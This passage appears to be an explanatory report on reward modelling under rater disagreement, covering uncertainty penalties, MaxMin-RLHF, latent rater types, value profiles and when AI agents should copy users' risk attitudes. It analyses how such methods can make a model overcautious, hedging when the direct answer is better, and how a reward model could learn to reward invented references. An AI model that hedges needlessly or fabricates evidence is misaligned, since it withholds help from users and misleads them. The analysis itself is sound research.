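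Wang and colleagues compared the predicted scores with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The predictions had several peaks for 38% of the answers that raters scored within one point of each other, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. The peaks therefore reflect human disagreement only loosely.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that most methods ignore raters' disagreement once they start training the final model, and proposes lowering the reward where raters disagree. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, ranking answers by their mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved the choice of the best answer by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with ranking by the mean alone.

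Penalising disagreement can also make a model more cautious. In an earlier example, 60% of raters valued the hedged answer 1 unit more than the direct one, and 40% valued the direct answer 3 units more. If everyone values the hedged answer at 0, the direct answer has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.96. With the penalty, its score is

$$0.6 - 0.4 \times 1.96 = -0.18$$

and the hedged answer wins, although the direct one is better on average. The size of the penalty is itself an attitude to risk, and it comes from the developer, not the raters.

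The spread of the predicted scores may be more useful for identifying comparisons that the reward model can't judge reliably. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in which the two answers' scores overlapped most, accuracy rose from 81% on all comparisons to 88% on the rest. A developer could send the uncertain comparisons to more raters.

### Separate rewards for each group

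If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, they can fit one reward model per group and combine the scores by a rule. Averaging them by population share would be much like reweighting. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point to a different rule from a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

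$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for group $g$, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose cautious people gain 1 unit from the hedged answer, tolerant people gain 3 from the direct one, and neither group gains anything from the other answer. Ignoring the penalty, a model that hedges with probability $q$ gives cautious people an average reward of $q$ and tolerant people $3(1-q)$. The lower of these is highest when $q = 0.75$, where both equal 0.75. This holds whether cautious raters make up 5% of the pool or 95%, so the rule protects users from a lopsided pool. It also gives a tiny group with unusual preferences as much influence as a large one.

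Preference labels alone can't determine which group is worst served. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but the group would then never count as worst served. The developer has to choose a common baseline, such as the value of getting no answer. Careless labelling would also distort the result, because it shrinks a group's score gaps, and in this example the group with the smaller gap gets its preferred answer three quarters of the time.

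Group rewards also work only if the groups differ in the trait that matters. In the previous section's pool, 75% of raters are cautious, and women are slightly more likely to be cautious than men. Separate reward models for each sex would favour the hedged answer by 0.50 points for women and 0.40 for men, whereas the true figures are +1 for cautious raters and −1 for tolerant ones. Both models would favour hedging, and the tolerant minority would still have no influence. To preserve differences in caution this way, a developer has to measure caution.

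### Inferring types of rater from their choices

A latent-type model needs no survey, only an anonymous ID that links each rater's labels. It assumes that the pool contains a few types of rater, each with its own reward function $r_k$ and share $\pi_k$, and looks for the types that make the labels most probable:

$$\max \sum_i \ln \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^+)-r_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^-)\big)$$

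Here $i$ stands for a rater and $j$ for one of that rater's labels. A common way to solve this is to guess the reward functions, calculate how likely each rater is to belong to each type, refit each reward function with the labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeat the last two steps.

In the earlier example, cautious raters choose the hedged answer 73% of the time and tolerant raters 27% of the time. Each choice of the hedged answer multiplies the odds that a rater is cautious by $e$, or about 2.7, and each choice of the direct answer divides them by $e$. If half the pool is cautious, the odds that a rater who chooses the hedged answer in eight pairs out of ten is cautious are $e^{8-2}$, or about 400 to 1. But if each rater gives only one label, the formula depends only on the overall share of labels for each answer, so the method can't recover the types. For this method, ten labels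 from each of 100 people are more useful than one label from each of 1,000.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found types of rater with written descriptions instead of reward functions. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model learned to predict ratings from profiles. The researchers then took 100 profiles and searched for a small set $C$ that predicted the ratings best when each rater was assigned to the closest one:

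$$\min_C \sum_i \min_{v\in C} \sum_j -\ln p(y_{ij}\mid x_j, v)$$

In DICES, two types of rater captured 60% of what raters' past ratings revealed about them. In a US opinion survey, two types captured 51%. The survey types largely matched political ideology, although the method had no demographic information. The DICES types cut across all demographic groups. For hate speech and moral judgements, a few types captured much less.

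The two DICES profiles describe a rater who tolerates offensive language well and one who reacts strongly to negativity. These may just be lenient and severe raters, and that difference could disappear when each rater compares two answers. A latent-type model of preference labels would avoid this problem, but its types could still reflect caution, medical knowledge or different readings of the instructions. To find out which, a developer could give a sample of the raters a risk questionnaire and compare scores across the types.

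### Predicting one person's judgements

A personal model goes further and predicts the choices of each individual. For preference labels, the objective is the usual one with the person's history $H_i$ added to the input:

$$\max_r \sum_{i,j} \ln\sigma\big(r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^+\mid H_i)-r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^-\mid H_i)\big)$$

The history can be a list of past labels or a value profile. Some language models can also use it without further training if the developer puts it in the prompt.

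Li and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms. They gave language models information from 100 of the 150 requests and had them predict each person's harm ratings for the other 50. GPT-4.1's errors are below, where 0.1 means 10 points out of 100.

| Information given to the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| All raters' average ratings | 0.254 |
| A value profile of the person | 0.233 |
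| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

Using the person's own ratings instead of average ratings reduced the error by 23%. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 0.195, almost the same as GPT-4.1.

Part of this gain probably comes from learning how severely each person rates in general. By the earlier estimate, raters' average scores in PluriHarms have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, correcting for severity alone would reduce the error from 0.254 to about 0.228, nearly half of the gain. Li and colleagues don't report a baseline that corrects only for severity. PluriHarms contains harm ratings of requests rather than choices between answers, so the 23% doesn't show how well a personal reward model would work.

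Value profiles did less well in PluriHarms than in the study by Sorensen and colleagues, which measured how much information about a rater reduced a model's prediction error (in log probability) on unseen ratings. In that study's four larger datasets, profiles preserved over 70% of the improvement that came from the ratings themselves. In PluriHarms, the profile achieved only 45% of the corresponding improvement (0.030 out of 0.067). The two studies measured error differently, and Sorensen and colleagues trained their model to use profiles, whereas Li and colleagues only prompted theirs.

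Profiles contained more useful information than demographics in every dataset that had both, except the political survey. Another advantage of profiles over a list of ratings is that people can read and correct their own. This matters because different values could explain the same ratings, so a profile is a guess. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want a company to infer their values at all.

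Personality could serve as a more compact profile. *PACIFIC* tests whether a language model can use Big Five traits to predict what someone will want in a new situation. The model was given five of a user's preferences on unrelated subjects and chose among four answers to a new question, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It was right 29% of the time when the preferences reflected a mixture of traits, and 63% when they all reflected the trait relevant to the question. A search tool that had learned to find the relevant preferences without trait labels raised accuracy from 30% to 43%.

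These figures overstate how well personality would predict a real person's choices, because a language model wrote the preferences to fit the traits. In the dataset, for instance, an anxious traveller prefers a three-hour layover and a calm one prefers 45 minutes. Fifteen people took a personality test and then judged questions written for their own dominant trait, and they approved of the intended answer 91% of the time. But the study didn't compare people with opposite traits on the same questions, so the intended answers might appeal to everyone.

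Models of individual raters benefit users only if the developer can tell which raters a user resembles, or if users supply their own labels. The benefit can also be small. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants picked the model trained on their own ratings only slightly more often than the one trained on everyone's.

### One answer, or several

A company that releases only one model can still give different users different answers if the model receives a profile or past labels as input. When no information about the user is available, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. If a user asks about a painkiller, a chatbot could give the dose, then explain who might want to ask a pharmacist first and why. This works only if raters favour such answers, and voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose answers that admitted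 fewer limitations. Some developers have no reason to preserve disagreement, such as those who hire raters only to extend their own judgement, the first of Coyne's three roles.

A more serious worry is that developers using these methods will mistake noise for a point of view. If 40 raters decided 20 comparisons each by coin toss, a developer could still sort them into a "cautious" half that chose the hedged answer about 59% of the time and a "tolerant" half that chose it about 41% of the time. Developers can check for this by testing each half on new labels from the same raters, where both halves would choose the hedged answer about 50% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues did this by checking their clusters on ratings they hadn't used to assign people. Such a test rules out pure chance, but not raters' habits in using the scale or their temporary states.

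### When to copy a user's attitude to risk

Even a perfect personal model might not be good for its user, because it could reinforce recklessness. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss when an AI agent, which acts for its user instead of only giving information, should share the user's attitude to risk. They distinguish agents that represent the user from agents that serve as tools. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name should copy the user's attitude, because other people will treat its actions as the user's own. An investment tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can choose the attitude or let users pick from a few.

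The case for copying a user's attitude to risk depends largely on whether people value that attitude for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, the gamble did them no harm, and an expert may overrule such caution. If the client also cares about not running such risks, the adviser wronged them despite the profit, which is a reason to copy a user's attitude.

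Copying users' choices can work against their goals. Someone who approves only safe investments will probably retire with less money, and a model trained on those approvals would learn to make the same mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a hundred, which is reasonable because the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions for its user is in the position of someone offered a hundred tosses, even if the user judges each decision in isolation.

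Copying a cautious user can produce reckless behaviour. A self-driving car that adopts its passenger's terror of being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. The developer therefore has to limit what the agent does as well as which attitudes it can adopt, particularly where other people would be harmed.

Credulity, which Clatterbuck and colleagues don't discuss, differs from risk tolerance. Reasonable people can accept different risks, but whether an unnamed trial exists is a question of fact. Li and Aral found that fake references increase trust as much as real ones, so a reward model that copied a user who never checks references could learn to reward invented ones. No study has tested this, but the case for developers setting the standard of evidence is stronger than the case for them setting the level of caution.

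Between complete copying and one fixed attitude for everyone, Clatterbuck and colleagues list several compromises:

- copying the user within limits;
- starting from a default that the user's choices can partly adjust;
- matching the attitudes common in the user's demographic group;
- offering a menu of agents with different attitudes;
- varying the attitude with the stakes, so that an agent is more careful with savings than with restaurant bookings.

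Matching demographic groups looks like the weakest of these, because demographics reveal little about an individual's risk tolerance. An advantage of a menu is that the developer can test each option and publish its record. For a travel agent, this could be the share of flights its users missed and the time they spent waiting in airports. To copy a user's attitude to risk, the developer first has to measure it, and Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting models to hypothetical lottery choices. They prefer to sort users into broad categories by asking them how willing they are to take risks, which fits the higher reliability of such questions.

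The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that a developer who knows nothing about the user should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. She compares this to a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver should get the passengers' permission before driving them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that Buchak counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain, which already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. In the painkiller example, Buchak's rule favours the hedged answer, so everyone who could safely have taken both drugs stays in pain.
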